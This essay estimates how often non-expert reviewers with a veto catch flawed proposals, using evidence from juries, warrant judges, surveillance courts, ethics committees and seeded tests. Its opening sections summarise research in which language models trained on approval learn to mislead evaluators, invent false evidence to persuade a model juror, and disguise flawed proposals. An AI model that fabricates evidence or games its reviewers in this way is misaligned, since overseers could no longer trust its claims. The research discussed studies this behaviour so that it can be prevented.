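Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). For the questions about passages, the program that scored answers during training was never given the passage, and the model received so little of it that about 86–88% of questions were impossible to answer. When Chandna and colleagues corrected this in one of the three settings and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They did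 not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It may be more relevant to a veto held by someone who does not understand the proposal, because a scorer who has never seen the passage can reward only how an argument sounds, much as a lay reviewer would. But the result was fragile. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened passages and a scorer without the passage, the model learned little but did not trade accuracy for approval.

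In a newer experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had language models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded them only for making another model, the juror, more confident of guilt. The prosecutors had a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence they presented was invented. With a sceptical juror, which began with a 10% belief in guilt, they invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after it. They also became much more persuasive. The larger of the two main models raised the juror's belief by 37 percentage points before training and 86 after.

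Scepticism did not protect the juror. One of the models used false evidence in 73% of cases after training against a juror who began at 50%, and in nearly all cases after training against the sceptical juror. If a proposer keeps learning from refusals, an organisation that responds to bad proposals by raising its threshold might get proposals with more false evidence instead of better proposals.

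Asking the proposer whether its claims are true may not help much, because the trained models also became worse at recognising their own invented claims. Combining guidance on acceptable ways to persuade with a penalty for unacceptable ones helped most, but a developer can apply such a penalty only if a person or program can detect the invented claims. Wei and colleagues used the same model as the juror and as the auditor that counted invented claims, so a reviewer that is easy to persuade may still be able to check a claim against a list when given that task. The juror was a model, though, and people may respond differently.

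Explanations can raise approval even when nobody has trained the proposer to persuade, as they did in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), with 25 people in each group, found a similar effect from a model's reasoning and from explanations written afterwards. A system trained on approval may therefore learn to supply explanations whether or not its proposals are good.

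### Flawed proposals that nobody makes

A veto can also prevent harm by discouraging people from making bad proposals at all. Suppose a proposer gains G from getting a proposal approved, and each attempt costs c in work, delay or reputation. A flawed proposal is then worth submitting only if

(1 − h)·G > c.

Suppose a veto blocks half of flawed proposals (h = 0.5) and a tenth of sound ones (f = 0.1), and approval is worth G to the proposer. A cost per attempt between 0.5G and 0.9G then deters people with flawed proposals but not people with sound ones. If the cost is below 0.5G, a second attempt is as worthwhile as the first, and a persistent proposer will keep trying until one succeeds. A veto with the same catch rate can therefore stop every flawed proposal or none, depending on the cost of each attempt.

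Suppose the cost is high enough that nobody submits the ten flawed proposals in every thousand. With L at 50 times B, the veto prevents 500B of harm and loses 99B by blocking sound proposals, for a net gain of 401B instead of 151B. But every proposal the reviewer refuses is then sound, so experts who examined only the refused proposals would conclude that the veto did only harm. Such an audit fairly tests a veto only if the veto doesn't affect what people propose.

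Economists disagree about how often this benefit outweighs the costs. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares ways for a principal, such as an employer, to use the knowledge of a better-informed agent with somewhat different interests. The principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, unless their interests differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected utility unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

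Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, shows that this conclusion depends on the model. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are likely enough. Deterrence also strengthens the case for a veto in the example above. If 1% of proposals would be flawed without the veto, a veto that deters all of them is worth having once L exceeds 9.9B, compared with 19.8B for one that deters none.

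Dessein's warning still matters, because a veto can do harm even if the reviewer never refuses a proposal. Suppose people respond to the veto by replacing their best ideas with duller ones that are certain to pass. The reviewer approves everything, but each of the 990 sound proposals is worth 0.7B instead of B, a loss of 297B per thousand proposals. If the veto also deters all ten flawed proposals, it produces a net gain of 203B when L is 50 times B, but a net loss of 97B when L is 20 times B.

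A low refusal rate is therefore compatible with a veto that deters bad proposals, one that makes good proposals worse, or one that people have learned to get around. It may also mean that the reviewer approves everything without looking, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. A seeded test can expose a reviewer who does this, but it cannot measure deterrence, because the examiner submits flawed proposals even when the veto would deter a real proposer.

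A veto also deters flawed proposals only if the proposer knows they are flawed and loses something when they are refused. An AI system that mistakenly believes its proposal is sound will submit it anyway. A system that loses reward for every refusal has as much reason to disguise its flawed proposals as to drop them, and it may learn whichever is easier.

To find out what a veto deters, an organisation has to look at proposals before they reach the reviewer. It could tell some randomly chosen teams that a lay reviewer may refuse their proposals, and the others that theirs will go straight to an expert. Experts would then assess every draft from both groups, including abandoned ones. Comparing the groups would show whether the prospect of lay review reduced the number of flawed proposals, made sound ones duller or led teams to hide flaws better. However, the expert check would itself deter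 some flawed proposals in the second group.

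## Juries and judges as reviewers of what they do not know

One can treat a criminal prosecution as a proposal to convict someone, and an acquittal as a veto. The proposal is flawed if the defendant is innocent. The catch rate is the share of innocent defendants that juries acquit, and the false rejection rate is the share of guilty defendants that they acquit. Jurors are better placed than the owner of the SmartVault because they can follow most of what the witnesses say. But they did not see the crime, and they may have to choose between experts whose work they can't assess.

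### How often juries are right

Courts rarely learn whether a verdict was correct, so researchers can't count a jury's mistakes directly. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) instead compares the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given without a jury. It uses 290 trials from 2000 and 2001 in which judges reported that verdict to researchers. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of them. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both usually convict, and verdicts drawn at random in the same proportions would have matched 62% of the time.

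To get from agreement to accuracy, suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

share of agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Setting this to 0.77 gives an accuracy of 0.87. (It also gives 0.13, since two people who are nearly always wrong agree just as often, but Spencer takes the higher figure.) Jury accuracy would be lower if judges are right more often than juries. If judges were 10 percentage points more accurate, the jury's figure would be 82%. It would also be lower than 87% if the same evidence tends to mislead both. Spencer finds both conditions plausible, so he treats 87% as a ceiling. For a well-known set of trials from the 1950s, where agreement was 80%, the ceiling is 89%.

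This method might appeal to an organisation that can't run a seeded test, because it only needs two reviewers to judge the same proposals separately. But it works badly when flawed proposals are rare. Two reviewers who approved everything would always agree, so the formula would estimate their accuracy as perfect even though they had caught no errors.

To separate the two kinds of mistake, Spencer built a second model that also used ratings of the evidence. Juries had convicted in 88% of the cases where they rated the evidence for conviction as strong, 60% where they rated it as medium and 22% where they rated it as weak. The model treats guilt as a hidden variable and finds the error rates that best reproduce the observed combinations of verdicts and ratings. It estimates that 28% of defendants were innocent, and that juries convict 25% of innocent defendants and acquit 14% of guilty ones.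 The catch rate is therefore 75% and the false rejection rate is 14%.

| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (standard error) | 75% (7 points) | 63% (9 points) |
| False rejection rate (standard error) | 14% (3 points) | 2% (2 points) |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.4 | about 30 |
| d-prime | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Innocent people convicted per 100 trials | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Guilty people acquitted per 100 trials | 10.1 | 1.4 |

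Judges may be slightly better than juries at distinguishing guilty defendants from innocent ones, but the difference in overall accuracy is only about 5 points, with a standard error just as large. Judges and juries differ more clearly in their threshold for conviction. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues analysed the same trials in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* and concluded that judges need less evidence than juries to convict.

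Compared with the judges, the juries acquit 3.4 more innocent people and 8.6 more guilty ones per 100 trials. Their threshold is better if convicting an innocent person does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as convicting a guilty one does good. Most people would put that ratio higher. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer.

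If L really is ten times B, though, the estimates are too rough to show whether these juries do better than acquitting everybody would. About 10% of the defendants they convict are innocent, or one for every nine guilty, which would make acquitting everybody slightly better. If the share were one standard error lower, at 7%, the convictions would do more good than harm. A country that never convicted anyone would also lose far more than the sum of the benefits of individual convictions.

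The trials came from Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County in Arizona, and researchers had picked the first two because their juries often failed to reach a verdict. The sample doesn't properly represent even those four places, and Spencer warns against using his estimates for anything except planning further studies. The estimates also depend on the choice of model. A simpler model gave a catch rate of 94% and a false rejection rate of 20%, but Spencer discarded it because it fitted the data much worse.

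His preferred model also assumes that judge and jury err independently, given the defendant's guilt or innocence and their ratings of the evidence. If a mistaken eyewitness convinces both, the model will tend to count an innocent defendant as guilty. The 75% catch rate is therefore more likely too high than too low.

Juries also get a lot of help. They hear a defence lawyer whose job is to find fault with the proposal, and they watch witnesses answer hostile questions, often for days. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found little evidence that complicated evidence or law explains why judges and juries disagree. If jurors often failed to understand, we would expect more disagreement in complicated cases, unless the judges failed to understand too. So the 75% probably describes laypeople who mostly understood the proposal and had heard opposed advisors, of the kind discussed earlier, defend and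 attack it. The figure would probably be too high for a lay reviewer who hears only from the proposer.

### Judges who hear only one side

Police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home, and the suspect is not there to object when they request it. The judge reads an officer's sworn statement and decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The judge knows the law, but knows only the facts the officer chose to write down.

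De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed more than 33,000 warrant applications that Utah police submitted electronically between 2017 and 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. Utah's system recorded when a judge opened and decided each application. The median review took three minutes, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Refusals took longer, with a median of nearly seven minutes, which suggests that judges start out expecting to approve and slow down if something looks wrong.

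The length of an application had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.07). After allowing for differences between judges, districts and types of warrant, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges spent about one minute more for every 600 extra words. They conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

The Utah judiciary disputes this. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it put the average review at about 12 minutes. That figure is compatible with a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews raise an average. The study's own average is almost 23 minutes, or nine minutes without 17 reviews that apparently lasted more than 60 hours. The judiciary also said it had pointed out inaccuracies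 in the data nearly a year before publication and that the researchers had chosen not to correct them. De Figueiredo and colleagues report that they looked into judges' complaints about software glitches and found no sign that the glitches had shortened the recorded times.

The share of flawed warrant applications that judges caught can't be calculated from the approval rate, because nobody knows how many applications lacked probable cause. Judges refused about 6.9% at the first submission. If 5% of applications were flawed, the judges could have caught anywhere from none to all of them. If 20% were flawed, they caught at most about 34%. The false rejection rate is easier to bound. Even if 20% of applications were flawed and every refusal was a mistake, the judges refused fewer than 9% of the sound ones.

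Experts could narrow the range by rereading a sample of approved warrants. If they found that 4% of all applications were flawed but approved, the catch rate could be no higher than 63%, even if every refusal was correct. Finding the true rate would also require the text of the refused applications, which de Figueiredo and colleagues could not obtain because the state agencies don't keep it.

They did read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, and found several with little or no basis for probable cause. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two people, without explaining what the DNA would show. They don't count such cases, so we can't calculate a ceiling from this sample. They also read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One of these, approved in 39 seconds, authorised the seizure of a rose gold iPhone with a broken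 screen protector and named no owner or place. Anyone who read that warrant could have spotted the problem without legal training, so the judge missed it through inattention.

Judges also differed widely. Some approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. The few judges without law degrees were more likely to approve, as were those who had never worked as prosecutors. Since the court did not assign applications at random, some judges may have received better ones. Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If the strict judges were also the more perceptive ones, this habit would send the weakest applications to the judges least likely to notice their flaws.

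About 10% of applications in Utah were refused or withdrawn the first time, and roughly 70% of those were later resubmitted and approved. One was submitted 17 times. The surviving records don't show how many officers had added missing evidence and how many had only changed the wording.

### Errors that a careful reader would miss

A judge can read every word of an application and still approve it because it misstates the facts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may secretly watch or search suspected spies and terrorists. It hears only the government, and the people under surveillance generally get no chance to challenge its orders later.

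According to the Justice Department, the court granted 157 of 257 applications as proposed in 2025, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 outright. The outright refusal rate of about 1% therefore leaves out the 97 applications that the judges modified or denied in part. Reviewers who can change a proposal have less need to refuse it, although these figures don't show whether the changes were improvements.

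To keep its applications accurate, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) requires an agent to compile a file with a document supporting every factual statement. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form before the application goes to court. The FBI introduced this procedure in 2001, after the court complained about errors in 75 applications.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) compared 29 surveillance applications with the files meant to support their factual statements. The FBI could not find the original file for four applications. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support, with an average of about 20 per application.

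According to the same office's final report, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the Justice Department later notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The department considered four of the errors material, meaning relevant to probable cause, but maintained that none had undermined the court's decisions. The files lacked support for another 209 statements, but the FBI later found that support elsewhere.

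The court had approved all 29 applications, but it did not necessarily miss 29 flawed proposals. If the department is right, the court was correct to approve every one. However, the department was judging its own applications, and the inspector general did not assess whether the errors mattered. Because the sample included no refused applications, the audit can't provide a catch rate or a false rejection rate.

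Close reading has limits. One of the four material errors was in an application that said the target had expressed support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke a response from law enforcement. The sentence would have looked normal to a judge. A careful reader might have noticed another of the errors, a missing statement about the reliability of one of two informants.

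Comparing a statement with its source often takes more patience than expertise, so a lay reviewer with access to the files could do some of it. If one statement in ten lacks support, a reviewer who picks ten at random and asks for the documents has a 65% chance of finding at least one problem. Checking twenty raises the chance to 88%. The reviewer should not say in advance which statements they will check. When the FBI and the Justice Department did their own accuracy reviews, they told field offices which applications they would examine, so the offices could gather documents beforehand. Those reviews found about 390 problems in 42 applications, or roughly nine each. They also accepted support from outside the file, so advance notice may be only part of the reason they did not find more.

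### Judges faced with science

American judges also decide what scientific evidence a jury may hear. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to assess whether an expert's methods are reliable. They may consider, among other things, whether other scientists reviewed the research before publication.

Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges on this task in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000). Each judge read a description of a study that an expert wanted to present in court. The study was either valid or had one of three flaws: a missing control group, an experimenter who might have biased the results, or a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the finding). Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

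Only 17% of the judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment would have admitted the evidence, and the study's validity made no difference to their decisions. As a veto, they would have rejected about 83% of flawed studies and about 83% of valid ones. Their likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, no better than chance, though they would have looked better than Spencer's juries if the experiment had used only flawed studies. The experiment may have missed a small difference between the two rejection rates, but a veto that rejects so many valid studies needs a large difference to be of much use.

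Peer review made no difference to the judges' decisions either, although a judge can check for it without knowing any science. The experiment did not test whether the judges were right to ignore it.

Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with a confound lower. The two groups did not differ in how they rated a study with a missing control group or a possibly biased experimenter. The trained judges were therefore better at recognising only one of the three flaws, and training may not be the reason, since judges who chose to study science may already have been better at this.

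The judges' decisions were also related to how well they thought jurors could evaluate scientific evidence, and how well cross-examination and opposing experts could expose its faults. Presumably the judges who trusted these later checks were more willing to admit the study. That is reasonable if the checks work, but a reviewer who relies on them should find out whether they do.

### Substance or procedure

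In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), two judges disagreed about what courts should do when they can't assess the science. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered that the lead content of petrol be reduced, and makers of lead additives challenged the order. The evidence about how much petrol contributed to the lead in people's bodies was technical and disputed. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down two to one, and the full court then upheld it five to four.

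David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal voted to uphold the rule but wrote separate opinions. Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to concentrate on how an agency reached its decision. If the agency had to disclose its evidence, answer its critics and explain its reasoning, scientists and the public could find the mistakes.

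Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, so judges were not entitled to stop reviewing the substance of agency decisions. He said judges should learn enough of the technical background to tell whether a decision was reasonable, but should not choose between reasonable views themselves. He thought no review was better than a "charade" in which a court endorsed a decision it had not really examined.

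The experiment by Kovera and McAuliff supports Bazelon's low opinion of judges as critics of science. But those judges read a short description, while the court in *Ethyl* had extensive arguments from both sides. In that respect the court was more like a jury, and Spencer's estimates suggest that people without special knowledge can do fairly well when someone attacks the proposal in front of them. The mixed results for scientific training give reason to doubt that the little background Leventhal proposed would be enough.

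Bazelon's approach depends on judges noticing when an agency has cut corners, which they are well qualified to do. It also puts the evidence in front of people who can judge it, so it works partly as a referral. The surveillance applications show how the approach can fail. The FBI had a demanding procedure, and its supervisors had to certify that they had followed it, yet the files were full of gaps. A reviewer who relies on procedure has to check that people followed it, and secrecy kept outside experts from checking.

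The Supreme Court later limited Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), ruling that courts generally can't make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), it required an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. This standard is closer to Leventhal's position, although a judge can find a gap in an explanation without knowing whether the decision is right.

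Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners added less lead to gasoline. The first vote in *Ethyl*, which struck down the rule, therefore looks like a false rejection. One case is poor evidence about courts in general, and the judges who voted to keep the rule understood toxicology no better than those who voted against it.

When an American court rejects an agency's decision, it often sends the matter back to the agency. Unlike in the referrals discussed earlier, the original proposer then does the reconsidering. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott followed such cases from the 1980s in *To the Chevron Station* (1990) and found that the challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of them. This figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct, because an agency may weaken a sound rule to avoid another lawsuit, or keep a flawed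 one and write a better explanation. It also leaves out flawed decisions that courts upheld and those that agencies never made because they expected a court to reject them. To learn whether reconsideration improved the decisions, independent experts could compare the original and final versions without knowing which was which.

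## Research ethics and animal research committees

In many countries, researchers who want to test a drug on people or operate on laboratory animals first need a committee's approval. In the United States, institutional review boards review research on people, and institutional animal care and use committees review research on animals. Both can refuse a study or demand changes. They usually have a few laypeople among many specialists, so their records are only indirect evidence of how well laypeople would do alone.

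### Laypeople among specialists

According to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), an American board that reviews research on people needs at least five members, including one with a scientific background and one without, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part. The Public Health Service has similar rules for animal committees, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012). It requires five members, including a vet, a scientist experienced in animal research, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no ties to the institution.

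Large institutions appoint many more members than this, but most of the extra ones are scientists. Hansen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, obtained the membership lists of 21 leading research institutions. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers, 15% were vets, 10% came from outside the institution, and 8% were non-scientists who belonged to it. The average committee had 23 members and decided by majority vote, so the four or so outsiders and non-scientists had no veto. They could all object and still lose by 19 votes to 4. In Sweden, outside laypeople and animal welfare experts must make up half of each committee, and in Australia a third.

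The person in a lay seat may not be a layperson. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a hospital's board to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist, 25 of them as a scientific member of such boards.

When a committee stops a flawed study, a statistician or a vet may have seen the problem. The committee probably catches a larger share of technical flaws than laypeople would without specialists. But it can also approve a flawed study that its lay members would have refused.

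### What lay members notice

*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) draws on recordings of 17 board meetings at large medical research centres and interviews with 15 community members. The boards seldom made these members the main reviewer of a study, and the members were hesitant to take that role. When they did review an application, they were more likely than others to raise confidentiality. They played a much larger part in discussing studies that the board had not assigned to them, and concentrated on the information participants received in the consent form. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientific view of the study more than they represented the community.

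Lay members are well qualified to judge a consent form. If they can't follow it, many patients won't be able to either, so they can judge this part of the proposal directly instead of relying on warning signs. But a clear form is little evidence that the drug is safe or that the study will answer its question.

Nobody seems to have measured how often lay members change a decision. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, found that some boards had lay members read entire protocols (the detailed plans of studies), while others had them check only parts, as a formality. At times their contributions proved very important. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a few voices often dominate the discussion, so attendance is a poor measure of influence. A large institution could measure the effect of lay members by having two panels review the same studies and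 choosing at random, each time, which panel includes them.

Specialists also judge proposals by outward signs. Faunalytics' *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*, a summary of a review of 12 studies, reports that committees sometimes took an applicant's credentials or earlier funding as a sign of quality and examined the application less critically. Relying on these signs makes approval more likely, and it helps only if well-qualified applicants submit fewer flawed studies.

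### What a second committee reveals

Committees rarely find out whether a decision was right, but a second committee can review the same protocols. As with judges and juries, their agreement then carries some information about their accuracy. Suppose two committees each refuse a share h of flawed protocols and a share f of sound ones, and that their decisions are independent once we know whether a protocol is flawed. They both refuse it with probability

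p·h² + (1 − p)·f².

Each committee refuses a share r = p·h + (1 − p)·f of all protocols, so if their decisions were unrelated, both would refuse with probability r². Subtracting this from the expression above gives the covariance of their refusals:

p·(1 − p)·(h − f)².

Suppose two committees review the same 1,000 protocols, of which 10% are flawed. Each committee refuses a share h of the flawed protocols and a share f of the sound ones, and the committees decide independently within each group. If h is 0.5 and f is 0.1, they would be expected to refuse 34 of the same protocols, compared with about 20 if their decisions were unrelated across all protocols. When some protocols are flawed and some sound, the covariance between the committees' refusals is zero only if h equals f, in which case a refusal gives no information about whether a protocol is flawed.

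Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, studied a random sample of 50 American animal committees. Each committee submitted three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and another committee reviewed them again. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and most of the protocols that one committee turned down were approved by the other. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, quotes their finding that agreement was no better than chance even for painful or terminal procedures.

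A sample of 150 protocols is too small to show that h equals f, which would mean the committees do no better than chance. For the committees in the example, the correlation between decisions would be only 0.12, and a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. If 1% of protocols were flawed instead of 10%, the correlation would be 0.017, and researchers would need about 27,000 protocols for an 80% chance of detecting it.

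Refusals were also scarce. According to Hansen and colleagues, the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols, so they had refused about three of the 150. If the second committees refused 30% of protocols at random, they would refuse all three 2.7% of the time and at least two 22% of the time. Even two matching refusals out of three would therefore have been weak evidence of agreement.

The second committees were harsher than the first. According to a 2001 note in *Animal Welfare*, Plous and Herzog acknowledged this but thought it did not fully explain their result. The home committees may have been lenient towards colleagues, and may also have known things about a study that were not in the paperwork. Rice reports that the second reviewers mostly or entirely failed to understand about 35% of the protocols, although such committees consist largely of animal researchers.

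Two committees can also disagree because they look for different faults. Suppose that 10% of protocols use too many animals and, independently, 10% provide too little pain relief. If one committee catches every case of the first fault and the other every case of the second, each stops 53% of flawed protocols and blocks no sound ones, yet across all protocols their decisions are unrelated. Requiring both approvals would catch every flaw. The formula does not account for this because the committees' decisions are not independent among flawed protocols. Shared errors, as with judges and juries, instead make two committees agree more than their accuracy justifies.

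There is some evidence that standards differ. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that Plous and Herzog's reviewers disagreed significantly about every aspect of the protocols except expected pain, for which they had detailed criteria. In Rebecca Dresser's 1989 study, 32 committees judged four invented protocols. They generally agreed that researchers should reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to assess whether using animals was justified. The committees could therefore recognise how much harm an experiment might do without agreeing on whether it was worth doing. Similarly, a lay reviewer may know that an action is irreversible but not whether it is a mistake.

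The home committees' approval rate is better evidence of their catch rate than the lack of agreement is. If a fraction p of protocols are flawed, a committee that refuses 2% of all protocols can refuse at most 2%/p of the flawed ones. If 10% are flawed, it stops at most a fifth of them. Plous and Herzog report that the reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. If all of those were flawed, the home committees stopped at most about 3% of them.

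That ceiling is probably too severe, because a poorly explained experiment may still do more good than harm and because committees often improve a study instead of refusing it. Varga cites Swedish records in which 18% of applications were approved only after changes, most of which made the procedures less harmful to the animals. A Thai ethics committee described in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* rejected only 2% of clinical studies but approved 85% with requests for revisions, so counting only refusals leaves out most of what such committees do.

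In a similar test of British research ethics committees in 2006, Emma Angell and colleagues compared decisions on 18 applications that three committees had each reviewed independently. The committees agreed on 11 and disagreed on 7. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29, but with so few applications the true figure could be zero or above 0.7. If half of the applications were flawed and the committees refused half of them, 0.29 would correspond to a catch rate of 77% and a false rejection rate of 23%.

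England's health research regulator has since run regular exercises in which several committees review the same application. In 2017, Trace and Kolstoe compared the minutes of two of these exercises and one earlier test. On average, only about a quarter to a third of the issues a committee raised were among the most common across the committees. If all the concerns are valid, each committee is missing many of them, though the disagreement itself may be harmless.

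### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

In the test that Kutz describes, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, submitted a deliberately flawed study to three commercial ethics boards, communicating only by email and fax. They invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the regulator's examples of products with significant risks. The protocol was vague and contained no proof that the device was safe.

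Of the three boards, one approved the study unanimously after asking for a simpler consent form. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The other two asked so many detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one said it had voted unanimously to reject the study, which he called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The manager of the other worried about infection and sepsis.

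The approving board had accepted a false statement that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device for sale, and concluded from this that no further risk assessment was necessary. A layperson could have quickly searched the agency's public database and found no such clearance. A layperson could also have asked to see the animal studies that the protocol mentioned and checked that the company existed, neither of which the board did.

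None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence or invented career. Two rejected the study because of its risks and missing evidence, without noticing the fraud. One of those two had found the company more credible because its website displayed a federal registration number. The investigators had obtained that number by filling in an online form, and the department that issued it did not verify the information.

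Two of the three boards caught the flawed protocol, but with so few cases the true catch rate for such boards could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The investigators chose boards with relatively light paperwork, so a typical board might do better. But the flaws were glaring, and boards might catch fewer subtle ones. All three boards reviewed the same protocol, so the test is weak evidence of how well boards catch other kinds of flaw. It also cannot show how often boards reject sound studies, because the investigators did not submit one.

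The test shows that an applicant can benefit from choosing the reviewer. If each board has an independent two-thirds chance of stopping a flawed study, an applicant who can try three boards has a 70% chance of getting at least one approval. The investigators also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to a surgical trial, and five others made enquiries.

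### Errors planted in journal articles

Medical journals have run larger tests of whether expert reviewers notice errors planted in a paper. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* reported adding eight weaknesses to a paper and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two of the eight, and 16% of them noticed none.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 of the journal's reviewers with papers that each contained nine major errors. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine (29%) in the first paper and 3 in the last. Training made little difference. Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has less reason to list every fault.

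These percentages are catch rates for individual errors, not for papers. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors would find at least one 95% of the time. If a proposal had only one serious error, the same reviewer would miss it 71% of the time. Tests that seed many flaws into one proposal can therefore make reviewers look much better than they would be at stopping a proposal with a single serious flaw.

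Referrals are less useful if experts miss this much. If the expert in the earlier example recognised only 29% of the flawed proposals that the lay reviewer referred, the two would together stop about 15% of flawed proposals instead of 45%. A lay reviewer who states a specific worry might help the expert look in the right place, but it isn't safe to assume that experts catch nearly everything.

### Approval without evidence of rigour

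Reviewers can also fail to ask for information they need. Swiss officials license animal experiments by weighing the expected knowledge against the harm to the animals. In *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016) searched 1,277 approved applications for seven standard protections against misleading results, including randomisation (assigning animals to groups by chance) and blinding (ensuring that the person measuring the results does not know which treatment each animal received).

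Of the applications, 56% mentioned none of the seven. Only 13% mentioned randomisation, 8% a calculation of how many animals the study needed, and 3% blinding. These omissions matter in judging whether a proposal is sound, because an experiment that can't produce a reliable answer harms animals for little benefit.

Vogt and colleagues consider several objections. The application form covered only three of the seven protections, but most applicants left out even those. Officials might reasonably leave scientific quality to other scientists, but not every experiment had gone through scientific review. Researchers might also take precautions without mentioning them. A separate survey of Swiss researchers suggested that some do, though it still found considerable room for improvement.

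A lay reviewer could look for these protections, because Vogt and colleagues chose items that someone can identify without expertise in the research topic. But refusing every application that mentions none of the seven items would be a crude rule. Suppose 20% of applications are flawed and all of those lack the items. Since 56% of all applications lack them, the rule would also block 45% of the sound ones, so a flawed application would be only 2.2 times as likely to be refused as a sound one. It would be better to send the form back and ask for the missing details, which would take an honest applicant little effort. Some applicants would just add the right words, so the committee would also need to check a few finished experiments to see whether the researchers had done what they promised.

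### How little anyone measures

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither the Food and Drug Administration nor the Office for Human Research Protections had assessed how effectively ethics boards' reviews protect people. The two agencies' inspections check whether boards follow the rules, and relatively few boards are inspected. U.S. federal agencies oversaw about 2,300 boards, but the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year and the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine ones.

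The effectiveness of review boards is hard to judge, partly because there are no validated measures and boards are only one of several protections for the people in a study. Academic research has not resolved this. Of the 198 papers covered by *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, 147 looked at administrative processes and only 7 studied research participants.

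GAO suggested several ways to measure effectiveness, including mock protocols, which would amount to a seeded test. The health department agreed with the recommendation and discussed possible methods at public meetings in 2023 and 2024, but adopted no new ones. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented because the department had convened experts to consider the options.

A useful test could estimate the average catch rate to within 10 percentage points with about 100 independent reviews of flawed protocols, and the false rejection rate just as precisely with another 100 reviews of sound ones. Boards could agree in advance to receive mock protocols without knowing when they would arrive. The test should use many different protocols, so that one unusually easy or difficult case doesn't determine the result.

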